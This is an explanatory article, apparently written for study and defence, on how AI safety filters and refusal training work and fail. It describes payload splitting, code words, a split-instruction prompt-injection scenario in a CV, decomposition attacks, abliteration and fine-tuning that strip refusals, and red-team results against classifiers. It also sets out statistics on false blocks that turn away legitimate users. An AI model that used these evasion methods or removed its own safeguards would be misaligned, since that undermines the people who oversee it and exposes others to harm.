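# Splitting harmful requests to pass AI safety filters, and altering models whose weights are public

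## How AI models are safeguarded, and what changes when their weights are public

A generative AI model is a program that produces new text, images or computer code in response to a request. The companies that build these models train them to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with a chemical weapon. The companies that offer them as online services add filters that check what users send and what the model produces. Two weaknesses in these safeguards have proved hard to fix. A user can split a harmful request into pieces that each look harmless, and if a developer has published a model for download, a user can change the model itself until it no longer refuses. Understanding why these methods work requires knowing where each safeguard is in the system, and a little about how a model produces its answers.

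A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns the tokens of a request into numbers, runs these through a long series of multiplications and additions, and ends with a probability for every token that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The numbers it multiplies by are called weights. A large model has billions of them, and training adjusts them until the model's predictions are what the developer wants. The model's context is the text it is working on at a given moment, made up of the operator's standing instructions, the user's messages, any attached documents and the answer so far. The model uses the same weights for every user, with a different context each time.

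Refusal training adjusts the model's weights further. Developers give the model harmful requests paired with refusals and shift the weights until a refusal becomes the most likely continuation. The model learns a tendency to refuse rather than a list of forbidden topics, and an unusual context can upset that tendency. A jailbreak is any input that makes a model do what its safety training should make it refuse. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic tried 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts on a version of its model Claude that had no other defence, and refusal training stopped only 14% of them. Those prompts included many of the most effective attacks then known, so the figure does not describe ordinary harmful requests. Still, this weakness is why operators of online services do not rely on refusals alone.

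### One request through a hosted service

A hosted model is one that people can reach only through a service whose operator keeps the weights. When a user asks such a model for a recipe for mustard gas, the operator may already know something about that user. Anthropic's *Safeguards* help pages cover identity verification, age assurance and a verification programme for cybersecurity work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), an account of the safeguards around its GPT-6 Astra model, describes a stricter refusal boundary for accounts the company has assessed as higher risk, so the same question can get different answers on different accounts.

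Next, the request goes to a safety classifier, a separate model that judges whether text is harmful. Anthropic trains its classifiers from a written list of what is and isn't allowed, which permits recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. Claude generates many sample requests and answers, both allowed and disallowed, software translates them and rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks, and the classifier learns from the results. If the classifier flags the request, the service can block it or take a milder step. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) mentions one such step, adding instructions to the model's context that steer the answer away from harm.

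If the classifier misses the request, the model itself should refuse. If the model answers anyway, an output classifier checks the text as it appears and can cut it off partway. Previously, one classifier checked the request and another checked the answer, and neither had access to both. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the pair with a single classifier that checks the answer together with the request, because attackers had learned to make the model use code words. An answer about "food flavorings" looks harmless without the request, which used the phrase to mean chemical reagents.

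The same team put a cheaper check in front. While a model computes each token it produces intermediate numbers, its activations, and a small program called a probe turns these into a probability of harm:

p = σ(W·ψ + b)

Here ψ is the activations, W and b are values the probe has learned, and σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe takes about 377,000 operations per token on a mid-sized model, compared with about 8 billion for even a small separate classifier. In a month of live traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the full classifier, and both were then used to make the final decision.

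The operator also keeps records. In *API Safeguards Tools*, Anthropic advises businesses that build on Claude to store an ID with each call so that they can trace forbidden content later. For some kinds of misuse, Anthropic summarises individual exchanges and analyses the summaries for each account to find conduct that breaks the rules only in aggregate. The last step is to ban the account. Anthropic (2026) reported 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026. Its January report gave 1.45 million for the previous six months (Anthropic, 2026). These totals include breaches of the terms of service and use from unsupported regions, so they are not counts of misuse. Some bans appear to have been mistakes. In the later period, 398,000 users appealed and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans, about one for every ten appeals.

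OpenAI protects Astra in much the same way, with refusals in the model, classifiers around it, and detection and disruption after the fact. But safeguards vary widely between developers, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes, and a hosted model may not have every layer.

### How to tell whether a filter works

Evaluating a filter requires both its attack success rate and its number of false blocks. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which an attack achieves its stated aim, and a false block is a legitimate request that a defence refuses. A filter can reduce the first number to zero by blocking everything, or the second by blocking nothing.

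Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, of which 1,000 are jailbreak attempts. In Anthropic's 2025 test, 86% of attacks succeeded without classifiers and 4.4% with them. At those rates, the classifiers would cut successful attacks from 860 a day to 44. They also raised refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points, which would add about 3,800 false blocks a day among the 999,000 legitimate requests, or nearly five for each attack stopped. At a false-block rate of 0.05%, the daily number would drop to about 500. Because legitimate requests far outnumber attacks, even a small error rate blocks many people, often ones with good reason to ask. OpenAI warned that Astra's extra checks would sometimes stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity.

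Anthropic ran into this with its first prototype. In a bounty programme 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on it, and nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning in that contest a single method that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. The prototype also refused so many harmless requests, and cost so much to run, that Anthropic doubted it was practical to deploy. Later versions had to improve on several counts together, and Cunningham and colleagues compared four of them:

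| System | Serious vulnerabilities found per 1,000 attack queries | Share of live queries refused | Computing cost (older system = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 0.01871 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 0.00885 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | 0.00878 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then classifier | 0.00505 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

A serious vulnerability here is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight target questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The last system does best on robustness and cost, though it refuses slightly more than the two before it. Its robustness figure is based on a single vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, and the exchange classifier's on two in 226,000, which is weak evidence for ranking one above the other.

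The 0.38-point difference in refusals came from a random sample of 5,000 conversations, so it amounts to about 19 conversations, and it was not statistically significant. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries, but Cunningham and colleagues define that figure as the share of all queries that the system flagged in a trial on live traffic. Some of the flagged queries were presumably real attacks, so the rate of false blocks should be somewhat lower.

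An attack success rate measures how often a single attempt works, but attackers try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 4.4% chance, the chance of at least one success in fifty attempts would be 1 − 0.956⁵⁰, or about 89%. Real attempts are not independent, because a filter that catches one wording will tend to catch similar ones, so this figure overstates the danger from someone who keeps making similar attempts. Even so, more attempts give an attacker a better chance, and the logs and bans are meant to limit how many a person gets.

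### The same request on a downloaded copy

Anyone can download, run and change the weights of an open-weight model. If the same person runs one on a private computer and asks the same question, no account is needed. Classifiers check the request and the answer only if the user installs them. The probe works on the model's own activations, but it is separate software that the user need not run. Any record stays on the user's machine, and the developer has no access to withdraw. Refusal training is the only layer that comes with the download, because it is stored in the weights. The model may therefore still refuse, but the user can also change the weights to alter that training.

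This applies to a private copy. A company can also offer an open-weight model as an online service with a full set of filters, and many people use such models only in that way. But the developer can no longer insist on the filters. Help Net Security, in *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), reported on a joint paper in which Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that the provider's safeguards "are no longer universally enforceable". A business that runs the model has to supply its own input filters, output checks, access limits and monitoring. Someone with bad intentions can leave them out, which Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) call trivial in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*.

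After a release, developers can also no longer monitor how people use the model, detect patterns of abuse or trace an incident to its source, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). This claim has some credibility because one of the two organisations behind the framework, the Chinese company Z.AI, develops open-weight models itself. The other, Concordia AI, works on AI safety and governance. The lack of monitoring attracts many legitimate users, who can keep sensitive data on their own premises, where no outside company reads it.

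Flaws in a model are harder to fix once its weights are public. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from the same company that could not be rolled back in this way and had more than three million downloads a month when they wrote. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but it protects only those who install it, and people who like the flaw will keep the old version.

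The developer also cannot revoke access once the weights are public. A host can close an account or withdraw a model altogether. If a developer takes down its own download page for public weights, the model becomes harder to find, but people who already have copies can still share them. Tse and colleagues therefore describe release as one-directional, because a company can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one.

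Finally, the user can edit the weights. Fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on a smaller set of data, can undo refusal training. So can abliteration, a direct edit of the weights that suppresses refusals and leaves most abilities in place. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards, and hold that enough fine-tuning will undo the safeguards of any model. A business can also weaken a model's refusals by accident when it fine-tunes the model on harmless data.

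Some closed models can also be altered, because their operators sell fine-tuning as a service, and researchers have used such services to elicit harmful behaviour. But the operator can inspect the training data and stop the job. Tse and colleagues point out that running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, which mostly limits the danger from these models to well-resourced actors. I would not rely on this too heavily, because one person can alter a model and publish the result, and others then need only the means to run it.

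### Open weights and open source

News reports and companies often call all downloadable models "open source", but the term is wrong for most of them. In software, it means that anyone can read a program's source code. The nearest equivalent for a model would be its training code and data. Cybernews explains in *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* that developers of open-weight models usually keep both secret. No single definition of open-source AI is generally accepted. Tse and colleagues point to two recognised ones, the Open Source Initiative's Open Source AI Definition and the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework, and treat openness as a spectrum that depends on which parts a developer releases and under what licence.

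Someone with a model's weights can remove its refusals without the original training data or code, so an open-weight release exposes the model to editing as much as a fully open release does. It also gives outsiders less information. They can test how the model behaves and examine its internal calculations, but they cannot check what it learned from or whether somebody tampered with the training.

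### Splitting a text and splitting a task

Payload splitting and decomposition attacks both get past a filter by showing it only fragments, but they leave different evidence for a defence to detect. For example, an operator might forbid its model to reveal the murderer in a detective novel. In payload splitting, the user cuts up the text of the forbidden question, sends the pieces separately so that each passes the filter, and has the model join them. The model's context then contains the whole question and the answer names the murderer, so a classifier that reads the whole exchange can still detect the attack. In a decomposition attack, the user splits the task into separate questions. He asks who had a key to the library, who stood to inherit and whose alibi failed, gets a permissible answer to each, and works out the murderer himself. Neither the forbidden question nor its answer ever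 appears. A stateless defence, which judges each request without regard to earlier ones, misses the attack because each request is permissible. A stateful defence, which judges each request together with earlier ones, has a better chance, at least if the user asks all the questions in one place.

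## Forbidden requests sent in pieces, from ChatGPT in 2023 to today's classifiers

Suppose an online service forbids its model to discuss pineapples, and its filter rejects every message containing the word. A user writes that A stands for "pine" and B for "apple", then asks for a poem about A joined to B. The filter finds no banned word and passes the message. The model joins the two halves and writes about pineapples. This is the simplest form of payload splitting, and it works because the filter checks the text before the model works out its meaning.

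The operator could block this with a second filter that checks the poem, or with a language model that interprets requests and can join the halves itself. The user can then make the meaning harder to work out, or ask for a poem that never names the fruit. Each extra step adds work for the filter, which is often a smaller and cheaper model than the one it protects.

### The attack on ChatGPT

Kang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Programmatic Behavior of LLMs*, took the idea of splitting harmful requests from computer security. Hackers have long cut malicious programs into parts that each pass a virus scanner and come together on the victim's machine. They argued that language models are vulnerable to the same trick because models behave more like computers as they get better at following instructions. Their closest parallel was return-oriented programming, in which an attacker takes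 control of a program and chains together scraps of code already in the computer's memory. An attacker can likewise combine abilities a language model already has, such as storing a piece of text under a name, joining two pieces, carrying out steps in order and choosing a step based on a condition. Developers can't easily train these abilities away because ordinary users rely on them too.

To test this, the team wrote 25 scenarios, five each for hate speech, conspiracy theories, phishing, scams and fake product recommendations. They sent each request to OpenAI's models plainly, then with each of three attacks. The attacks were splitting; obfuscation, which misspells or replaces the telltale words; and virtualisation, which builds up a fictional setting over several messages and makes the request inside it. An attack counted as successful only if it triggered neither the input nor the output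 filter and the model gave a usable answer.

OpenAI's defences stopped 12 of the 25 plain requests. Splitting got 11 of those 12 through, and the other two attacks got all 12 through. The remaining 13 requests, including every scam and every fake recommendation, had passed without an attack, perhaps because OpenAI did not count such uses as malicious. The results for splitting therefore depend on 12 cases, and the researchers allowed up to nine tries per prompt. These results show that simple methods beat the filters of the time, but there are too few cases to estimate how often.

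The researchers reported the problem to OpenAI in January 2023. OpenAI changed its defences and many of the exact prompts stopped working, though modified versions still got through. Newer models have long since replaced those in the experiment, an early ChatGPT and related models, so these success rates do not apply to current systems.

An awkwardly worded request might have produced poor text, so the team also asked people to rate how convincing scam emails from several models were on a five-point scale. ChatGPT's emails scored 4.42, compared with 2.26 for the older text-ada-001 and 1.94 for GPT2-XL. The models best at following instructions were therefore the easiest to attack in this way, and they also wrote the most convincing scams.

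Kang and colleagues estimated that generating one email with a model cost between 0.64 and 1.6 US cents, compared with about 10 cents for a human writer earning a call-centre wage of $1.80 an hour and taking 3 minutes 20 seconds. The 1.6-cent figure looks too low. At the price of text-davinci-003, one of the models tested, 0.64 cents paid for about 320 tokens. The upper estimate is based on a price of $0.0003 per token, at which 320 tokens would cost 9.6 cents, about as much as the human. The saving was therefore clear only at the lower price, and neither estimate for the model includes the time an attacker spends finding a prompt that works. The team expected prices to fall and thought that openly available models would make such emails cheaper still.

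### Split instructions in a CV

Later in 2023, *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt*, a paper on a worldwide competition in manipulating language models, included payload splitting in its catalogue of attacks. The catalogue credits Kang and colleagues and gives two other names for the method, token smuggling and fragmentation concatenation attack.

In these cases the person typing the request wants the forbidden answer. Splitting also occurs in prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in material that a model reads and the model follows them as if its user had given them. Prompt injection is the first entry in the 2025 list of risks for language-model applications from OWASP (2024), a software security foundation. In one scenario from that entry, *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, a job applicant scatters the parts of an instruction through a CV. When the employer's screening model evaluates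 the CV, it combines the parts and recommends the applicant regardless of the CV's actual contents.

Here the model's user is the victim, and the attacker doesn't need an account with the service. *Agentic AI Security* (2025), a survey of attacks on AI systems that carry out tasks, places the weakness at the point where a model merges several texts. A scanner that checks each section or document separately is much less likely to recognise the split instruction, but the model reads all the parts together. The same weakness affects other systems that gather documents before answering.

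Some applicants try to manipulate screening models. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* analysed about 200,000 real CVs and found hidden instructions in roughly 1% of them. The numbers rose sevenfold between July 2024 and November 2025, according to Duke University's *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools*. These counts don't show how common splitting is, because they cover all hidden instructions and an applicant who faces no filter has no reason to split one.

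### The argument that no filter can be complete

Kang and colleagues suspected that the trouble with input filters was fundamental. The only general way to find out what a complex program will do is to run it, so a filter that reads a request without running the model is bound to miss some attacks. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, developed this into a formal argument. They describe a filter as a function f. The operator chooses a set P of permissible texts, and then

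f(x) = x if x is in P, and f(x) = x′ otherwise,

where x′ is a permissible substitute such as a refusal. Their main target is what they call semantic censorship, in which P depends on what a text means and not just on which words it contains.

Glukhov and colleagues start from Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in the theory of computation. No procedure can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Only some programs behave maliciously, so no filter can sort every possible program correctly into harmful and harmless. Glukhov and colleagues concede that the theorem is about idealised machines with unlimited memory and does not strictly apply to real ones. But virus scanners have much the same difficulty in practice.

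Their other argument does not assume unlimited memory. The operator again forbids its model to name the murderer, but a user and the model agree on a code in which "The weather is mild" means "The butler did it". The two sentences carry the same information for this user, so a consistent filter on meaning would have to block both. But the user could have chosen any code, and every innocent sentence has a forbidden meaning in some code.

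In the paper, a one-to-one mapping g turns each text in a forbidden set into a permissible one, and a user who knows the inverse, g⁻¹, can turn it back. A filter that checks only the model's answer cannot detect whether someone has applied g, so it must block everything if it is never to let forbidden content through. The set of permitted texts, P, is then either empty or contains every text.

The proof holds under its assumptions, but real services depart from them in several ways. One assumption is that the model can apply any code without error. When Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks that split the request and disguised the answer, Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. An attacker who uses this kind of disguise is therefore much less likely to get a correct answer to a hard technical question.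 The gap between the two attacks also suggests that a better disguise might reduce accuracy less.

The conclusion that a filter must block everything follows only if the operator tolerates no leaks. Operators accept that a filter will miss some harmful requests and block some harmless ones. They need to know how many attacks get through and how much effort each one takes, which the proof doesn't cover.

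It also assumes that the filter checks only the answer. The user has to tell the model about the code, usually in the request, so a filter that checks the request and the answer together might detect it there. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that their strict result does not cover such filters, and they did not consider methods that examine a model's internal calculations. They expect the difficulty with programs to remain, and they note that decomposition attacks would still work.

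Their most extreme attack works in theory but would be hard to carry out. If a filter allows just two answers, a user can let one stand for 0 and the other for 1, and extract a forbidden text one bit at a time. At eight bits per character, a page of 2,000 characters would take 16,000 requests, and the model would have to compose the same page every time. An operator that keeps records would have a good chance of noticing. Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating misuse as a computer security problem, with access controls and user monitoring alongside the filters.

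### Anthropic's first classifiers

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* trained an input classifier to block requests that try to set up coded communication or that ask for answers nobody could understand without seeing the request. After each token, an output classifier estimated how likely the complete answer was to be harmful, and it stopped the answer once the estimate passed a threshold.

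The bounty programme on the prototype offered people up to $15,000 for a method that extracted answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants tried many methods, including splitting tasks into innocent-looking parts, and submitted 113 reports. Nine reports got answers to more than six questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give, but none did so for all ten. When the graders required about the same detail as an unguarded model, no report succeeded on more than five questions.

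Many of the best results exploited the grading. Some participants reworded a question until it looked harmless, and others got very long answers that collected points for general technical detail. Anthropic therefore thinks many of the high-scoring answers scored higher than their usefulness to an attacker justified. But a mildly worded question that gets a useful answer is a real way around a filter, and the scoring could not reliably separate such answers from those that only exploited the grading.

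The prototype achieved this by refusing about 44% of all traffic on Claude's public website. Anthropic then improved its training method and built new classifiers for the same subjects, which refused about 1.74%. A version that covered only chemical weapons raised refusals by the 0.38 percentage points described earlier. The increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry, so people with an ordinary interest in chemistry were the most likely to be wrongly blocked. These classifiers also increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

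Anthropic also replayed a random sample of the bounty prompts against different combinations of defences, using the earlier classifiers from the bounty programme. With refusal training alone, 14% of the attacks succeeded. The input classifier cut this to 2%, and the output classifier to 0.5%. Most of the improvement on these prompts therefore came from screening requests, which payload splitting is meant to defeat.

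### Reading the request and the answer together

Splitting did turn out to be a weak point. When Cunningham and colleagues tested this design again, attackers scattered pieces of a forbidden question through a long piece of code and had the model put them together. The researchers call this a reconstruction attack, and it is the 2023 method on a larger scale. The input classifier received harmless fragments, and attackers could get the answer past the output classifier by having the model disguise it, as in the "food flavorings" example.

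The exchange classifier, which replaced this pair, first checks the request by itself. It then reads the answer in small batches of tokens, each time along with the request. Reconstruction attacks can often be detected at this stage, because the model has to put the pieces together before it can answer, which the input filter could not do, and the result tends to look like the ciphers that the classifier was already trained to block. The team used an input classifier to read whole exchanges and needed no special training for this.

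The probe, the cheap first check on the model's own calculations, required more work. It has to judge unfinished answers, but each training example has a single label for the whole exchange, and a harmful answer may open with sentences that would suit a harmless one. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% on such an opening. Cunningham and colleagues average the probe's score over 16 tokens, so that one odd token cannot trigger an alarm, and weight the training error at token t by

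w_t = exp(z_t/τ) / Σ_s exp(z_s/τ)

where z_t is the averaged score, the sum runs over all the scored tokens s in the exchange, and τ is a constant that they set to 1. Tokens with low scores get almost no weight, so the probe can pass a harmless opening without penalty. A confident false alarm gets a large weight, because in use a single alarm blocks the rest of the answer.

Combining the probe with a separate classifier worked better than combining two separate classifiers, because the probe and the classifier shared fewer errors. The new combination also used much less compute. If the older pair used about as much as the 2025 classifiers, the final system adds less than 1% to the compute needed to run the model.

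Red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its flaws, again tried to break each version, this time with eight questions. A jailbreak counted as universal if it got answers to all eight with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. The red-teamers found four universal jailbreaks against the older pair, after an average of 27 hours each, and one against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. They found none against the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours.

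These numbers are evidence of progress, but the tests were not identical. Anthropic changed the rewards and replaced four of the eight questions between campaigns, and the classifiers were protecting different versions of Claude. Bounty participants found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage cascade, the version before the final one, but more skilled attackers outside the programme found several, with considerable effort and automated tools. The clean result for the final system is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

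Errors in the surrounding software can defeat even a perfect classifier. In the 2025 programme, a programming error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had raised an alarm, which made one report appear to contain a universal jailbreak.

All these red-team results concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic can write new rules and train classifiers for other subjects, but the tests provide no evidence about hate speech or phishing, two of the subjects in the 2023 experiment.

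### Which layer fails most

Dhahbi and Thimmaraju (2026) covered a wider range of subjects in *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses*. They disguised 81 harmful requests in 13 ways and sent them to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all 2025 models that now have successors. Each disguise targeted one of four possible checks: the request's wording, the request's purpose, the answer's wording or the answer's purpose. A language model graded each response as a full refusal (0), a partial leak (one third), a majority leak (two thirds) or full compliance (1). The table gives the average grade as a percentage, so lower is safer.

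| Check that the disguise targeted | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | 7% | 7% | 21% |
| Wording of the request | 10% | 8% | 22% |
| Purpose of the request | 62% | 45% | 72% |
| Wording of the answer | 87% | 51% | 78% |
| Purpose of the answer | 82% | 80% | 78% |

Payload splitting, which belongs in the second row, now does slightly worse than asking directly. It scored 7.0% on GPT-5 (compared with 7.4% for plain requests), 4.5% on Claude (7.4%) and 15.6% on Gemini (21.4%). Claude's responses sometimes mentioned the attempt to split the request before refusing it. The differences are small for 81 requests, but there is no sign that simple splitting still helps. The study did not test the more elaborate version that got past Anthropic's older classifiers by combining many scattered pieces with a disguised answer.

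Prompts that disguised the answer worked best, and Dhahbi and Thimmaraju conclude that checks on outputs are the weakest layer. The evidence is less direct than it looks in the table, because those prompts also gave the request a respectable purpose and so targeted two checks at once. Only the increase over the third row can reflect a weakness in the output checks. For Claude, disguising the wording of the answer raised the score by only six points. The researchers also had no access to the companies' systems and could not see which filters were running, so some subjects may have had no output filter to defeat.

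The grading adds another uncertainty. Some requests were disguised as questions about how to detect or investigate a crime, and a responsible answer to such a question can contain details that a grader counts as a leak. The grader, Claude Sonnet 4, was also one of the models tested, though it agreed with human judgement on 91 of 100 sampled responses.

The table shows a large gap between disguising the words of a request and disguising its purpose. Models from 2025 had learned to recognise misspellings and split sentences, but giving a plausible reason for asking often still worked. *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* (2025) describes a related failure. In its experiments, leading models remained vulnerable when a request's structure or medium changed but its meaning stayed the same. The paper proposes a guardrail that uses a language model's ability to understand the rearranged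 request.

A model's refusal of one wording is therefore weak evidence that it will refuse another. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends that evaluators test many versions of a request with the same meaning, and report how much more often new types of attack succeed than known ones. Without that comparison, a low success rate for split sentences would be little evidence of safety, because developers have known about the method since 2023.

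## Harmful tasks divided into harmless questions

A decomposition attack splits a forbidden project into individually harmless questions and asks them in separate chats. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this structure with someone who wants to build a robot and asks about battery chemistry in one chat, motor torque in a second and sensor calibration in a third. None of the answers describes a robot, but together they help the person build one.

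Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) point out in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* that payload splitting still ends in a forbidden answer, which an output filter can block. In a decomposition attack, each answer is correct and harmless, and only the combination is harmful.

Even a better classifier cannot tell a harmful user from a legitimate one if it sees only a single request and both send the same text. Suppose 1,000 people ask the same question about motors, and one of them needs the answer for something forbidden. The classifier must either block the 999 legitimate users along with the attacker or answer them all, and more training will not help because the texts are identical. For *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) assembled 91 harmful tasks that required 365 separate pieces of work. They also collected 11,393 requests for the same pieces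 from users with no harmful purpose, about 31 for each piece. To tell the two groups apart, a defence needs information from outside the request, such as what else the same person has asked.

### Measuring what answers give away

Safeguard tests usually record whether a model produced forbidden text. A decomposition attack succeeds without any, so these tests don't detect it. Glukhov and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of attacker. A security adversary wants a particular forbidden output and either gets it or doesn't. An inferential adversary wants to learn something, and succeeds to the extent that the model's answers make him more confident of the truth.

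Let p be the probability that the attacker gives to the correct answer to a forbidden question before he uses the model, and p′ the probability he gives it afterwards. The leakage is

L = p′ · log(p′/p)

The logarithm measures how much the attacker's confidence has grown, and the factor p′ gives more weight to attackers who end up nearly certain. With base-2 logarithms, a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% counts as 0.03 bits and a rise from 10% to 90% counts as 2.85. Without p′, the two would count the same because both are ninefold. The measure leaves out anything the attacker already knew.

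An operator can try to limit the leakage from each answer. Call the limit ε, and apply it to the average leakage in the worst case, whatever the attacker asks and whatever he believed beforehand. Glukhov and colleagues prove that k answers then leak at most

kε + D

where D measures how far the answers depend on one another in ways that the secret itself does not explain. D is zero if the secret fully determines every answer. It can be large when pieces mean nothing alone, like a coded message and its key, each of which leaks nothing until somebody has both.

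A small example of what this bound allows counts leakage in plain bits, without the weighting by p′. A company runs a treasure hunt in a house with eight rooms and forbids its model to reveal which one contains the prize. All eight are equally likely, so the secret holds log₂ 8 = 3 bits. The filter passes any answer that gives away at most 1.5 bits. If a player asks which room has the prize, the filter blocks the answer because it would give away all 3 bits.

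Instead, the player asks whether the prize is upstairs or downstairs, then whether it is on the left or the right, then whether it is at the front or the back. Each answer halves the number of possible rooms, from eight to four to two to one, and so reveals 1 bit. All three answers pass, and the player knows the room. Because the limit applied to each answer separately, it allowed three answers to reveal up to 3 × 1.5 = 4.5 bits, more than the 3 bits in the secret.

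### What a stricter limit costs

The company could set its limit by the total instead. To keep the average leakage over three answers to 1.5 bits, it must allow only 0.5 bits per answer. Glukhov and colleagues describe a simple way to do this, which is to withhold answers at random. The model gives its real answer with probability

t = ε / (largest average leakage from any one answer)

and otherwise returns something useless, such as an empty reply. If the model already refuses to name the room, the largest leakage from one answer is 1 bit, so t = 0.5. Half the answers to such questions disappear, for everyone. A visitor who only wants to know whether to climb the stairs gets a reply half the time.

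The model can answer a smaller share of these questions when the company has to plan for more of them. If a player can ask thirty, the limit falls to 0.05 bits per answer, and the model may reply to only one such question in twenty. The protection also holds only on average. In the three-question version, one player in eight gets all three answers and learns the room.

A cleverer method than random withholding might keep less from legitimate users, but Glukhov and colleagues prove that every method that enforces such a limit also caps what those users can learn. The cap is lowest when a user's subject overlaps closely with the forbidden one, so a chemistry student would lose more than a historian if the forbidden subject were chemical weapons. Applying the limit exactly would also require the operator to list every forbidden question and estimate what attackers already believe. Nobody can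 do that for a general-purpose model, so the result is more useful for understanding the trade-off than for designing a filter.

In the same paper's tests of the attack, two small models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, questioned a 70-billion-weight Llama model behind input and output filters. The small models had to answer multiple-choice questions that test hazardous knowledge, 35 in biology and 64 in chemistry. The filter flagged all of these questions when they were asked directly. Each attack used about six indirect questions. For comparison, the small models also tried an automated jailbreak that rewrites a prompt until the larger model complies.

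Decomposition leaked between 1.5 and 2.4 times as much as the jailbreak, depending on the subject and the attacking model. The difference was statistically significant in three of the four comparisons. Decomposition also set off the filters less often, averaging at most 0.34 times per attack, compared with up to 2.07 for the jailbreak. But the experiment measured only the ability to choose the right option in a test, which is much easier than carrying out a dangerous project.

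### A capable model and a willing one

In the treasure hunt, the attacker combines the answers himself, but he could also have a second model do it. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) point out in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that many harmful tasks have a difficult but harmless part and an easy but harmful part. A capable model that would refuse the whole task will do the difficult part, and a weaker model that rarely refuses, but couldn't do the whole task alone, will do the easy part.

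The team tested four kinds of task: code with a deliberate security flaw, explicit images, hacking scripts, and tweets meant to turn particular people against a politician. For the code and the images, the team decided how to divide the work. For the scripts and the tweets, the weak model generated related harmless tasks, the capable model solved them, and the weak model used the solutions as examples.

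The study also included a control in which one model did all the parts. If dividing the task were enough by itself, the weak model should have done about as well in the control as the two models did together.

| Task | Weak and capable model | Weak model alone | Weak model doing all the parts | Capable model alone | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed code | Llama 2 70B, Claude 3 Opus | 2.0% | 3.3% | 0.0% | 42.7% |
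| Flawed code | Mistral 7B, Claude 3 Opus | 24.3% | 17.0% | 0.0% | 49.7% |
| Hacking scripts | Mixtral 8x7B, Claude 3 Opus | 10.8% | 8.5% | 1.5% | 21.5% |
| Explicit images in unusual settings | Stable Diffusion 1.5, DALL-E 3 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 30.0% |

In these cases the gain came from the second model, and its size varied widely. A capable model adds most to a partner that is willing to do a task but lacks the ability. Llama 2 70B could hardly do the coding task alone, so help from Claude made a very large difference. Mistral 7B already succeeded about a quarter of the time, and the same help doubled its rate. With Mixtral 8x7B, the gain on flawed code was only six points, from 25.3% to 31.3%.

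The evidence for the tweets is weaker. GPT-4 simulated the targets using posts from accounts linked to a Russian disinformation operation, so the study did not show that the tweets changed any real person's opinion. GPT-4 was also used to evaluate the code and the scripts, though the researchers labelled the images themselves without knowing which method had produced each one. They tried only simple jailbreaks on the capable models, and thought better ones might beat the combination on some tasks. All these models are now old, and the results matter mainly as the first demonstration that a model can contribute to harm without giving a harmful answer.

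Jones and colleagues expected the problem to grow as models improved, and Liao and colleagues tested a similar arrangement on newer models. They gave 600 harmful goals to an open-weight model with 14 billion weights that did not refuse requests. It wrote five mild questions for each goal, another model answered them, and the first model combined the answers. Only the answering model changed between tests. Four language models then compared the combined results in pairs and chose the one that would help an attacker more. Within two model families, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, they often chose the results from larger models.

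The answering models showed no sign of refusal for about 90% of the questions, refused 7% in part and refused 3% outright. GPT-5.2 had the highest rate of partial refusals, at 19% of its questions, but its combined results still compared well with the other models' because a partial refusal can contain useful information. DeepSeek's model refused 11% outright and produced less harmful results. Refusals can therefore still help when a question contains traces of its purpose, provided the model withholds the whole answer.

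Liao and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect more risk from better models. Let R be the probability that a model's answers combine into something forbidden, and R* the same probability for an ideal model that had learned the patterns in its training data perfectly. For k questions,

|R − R*| ≤ √(kΔ/2)

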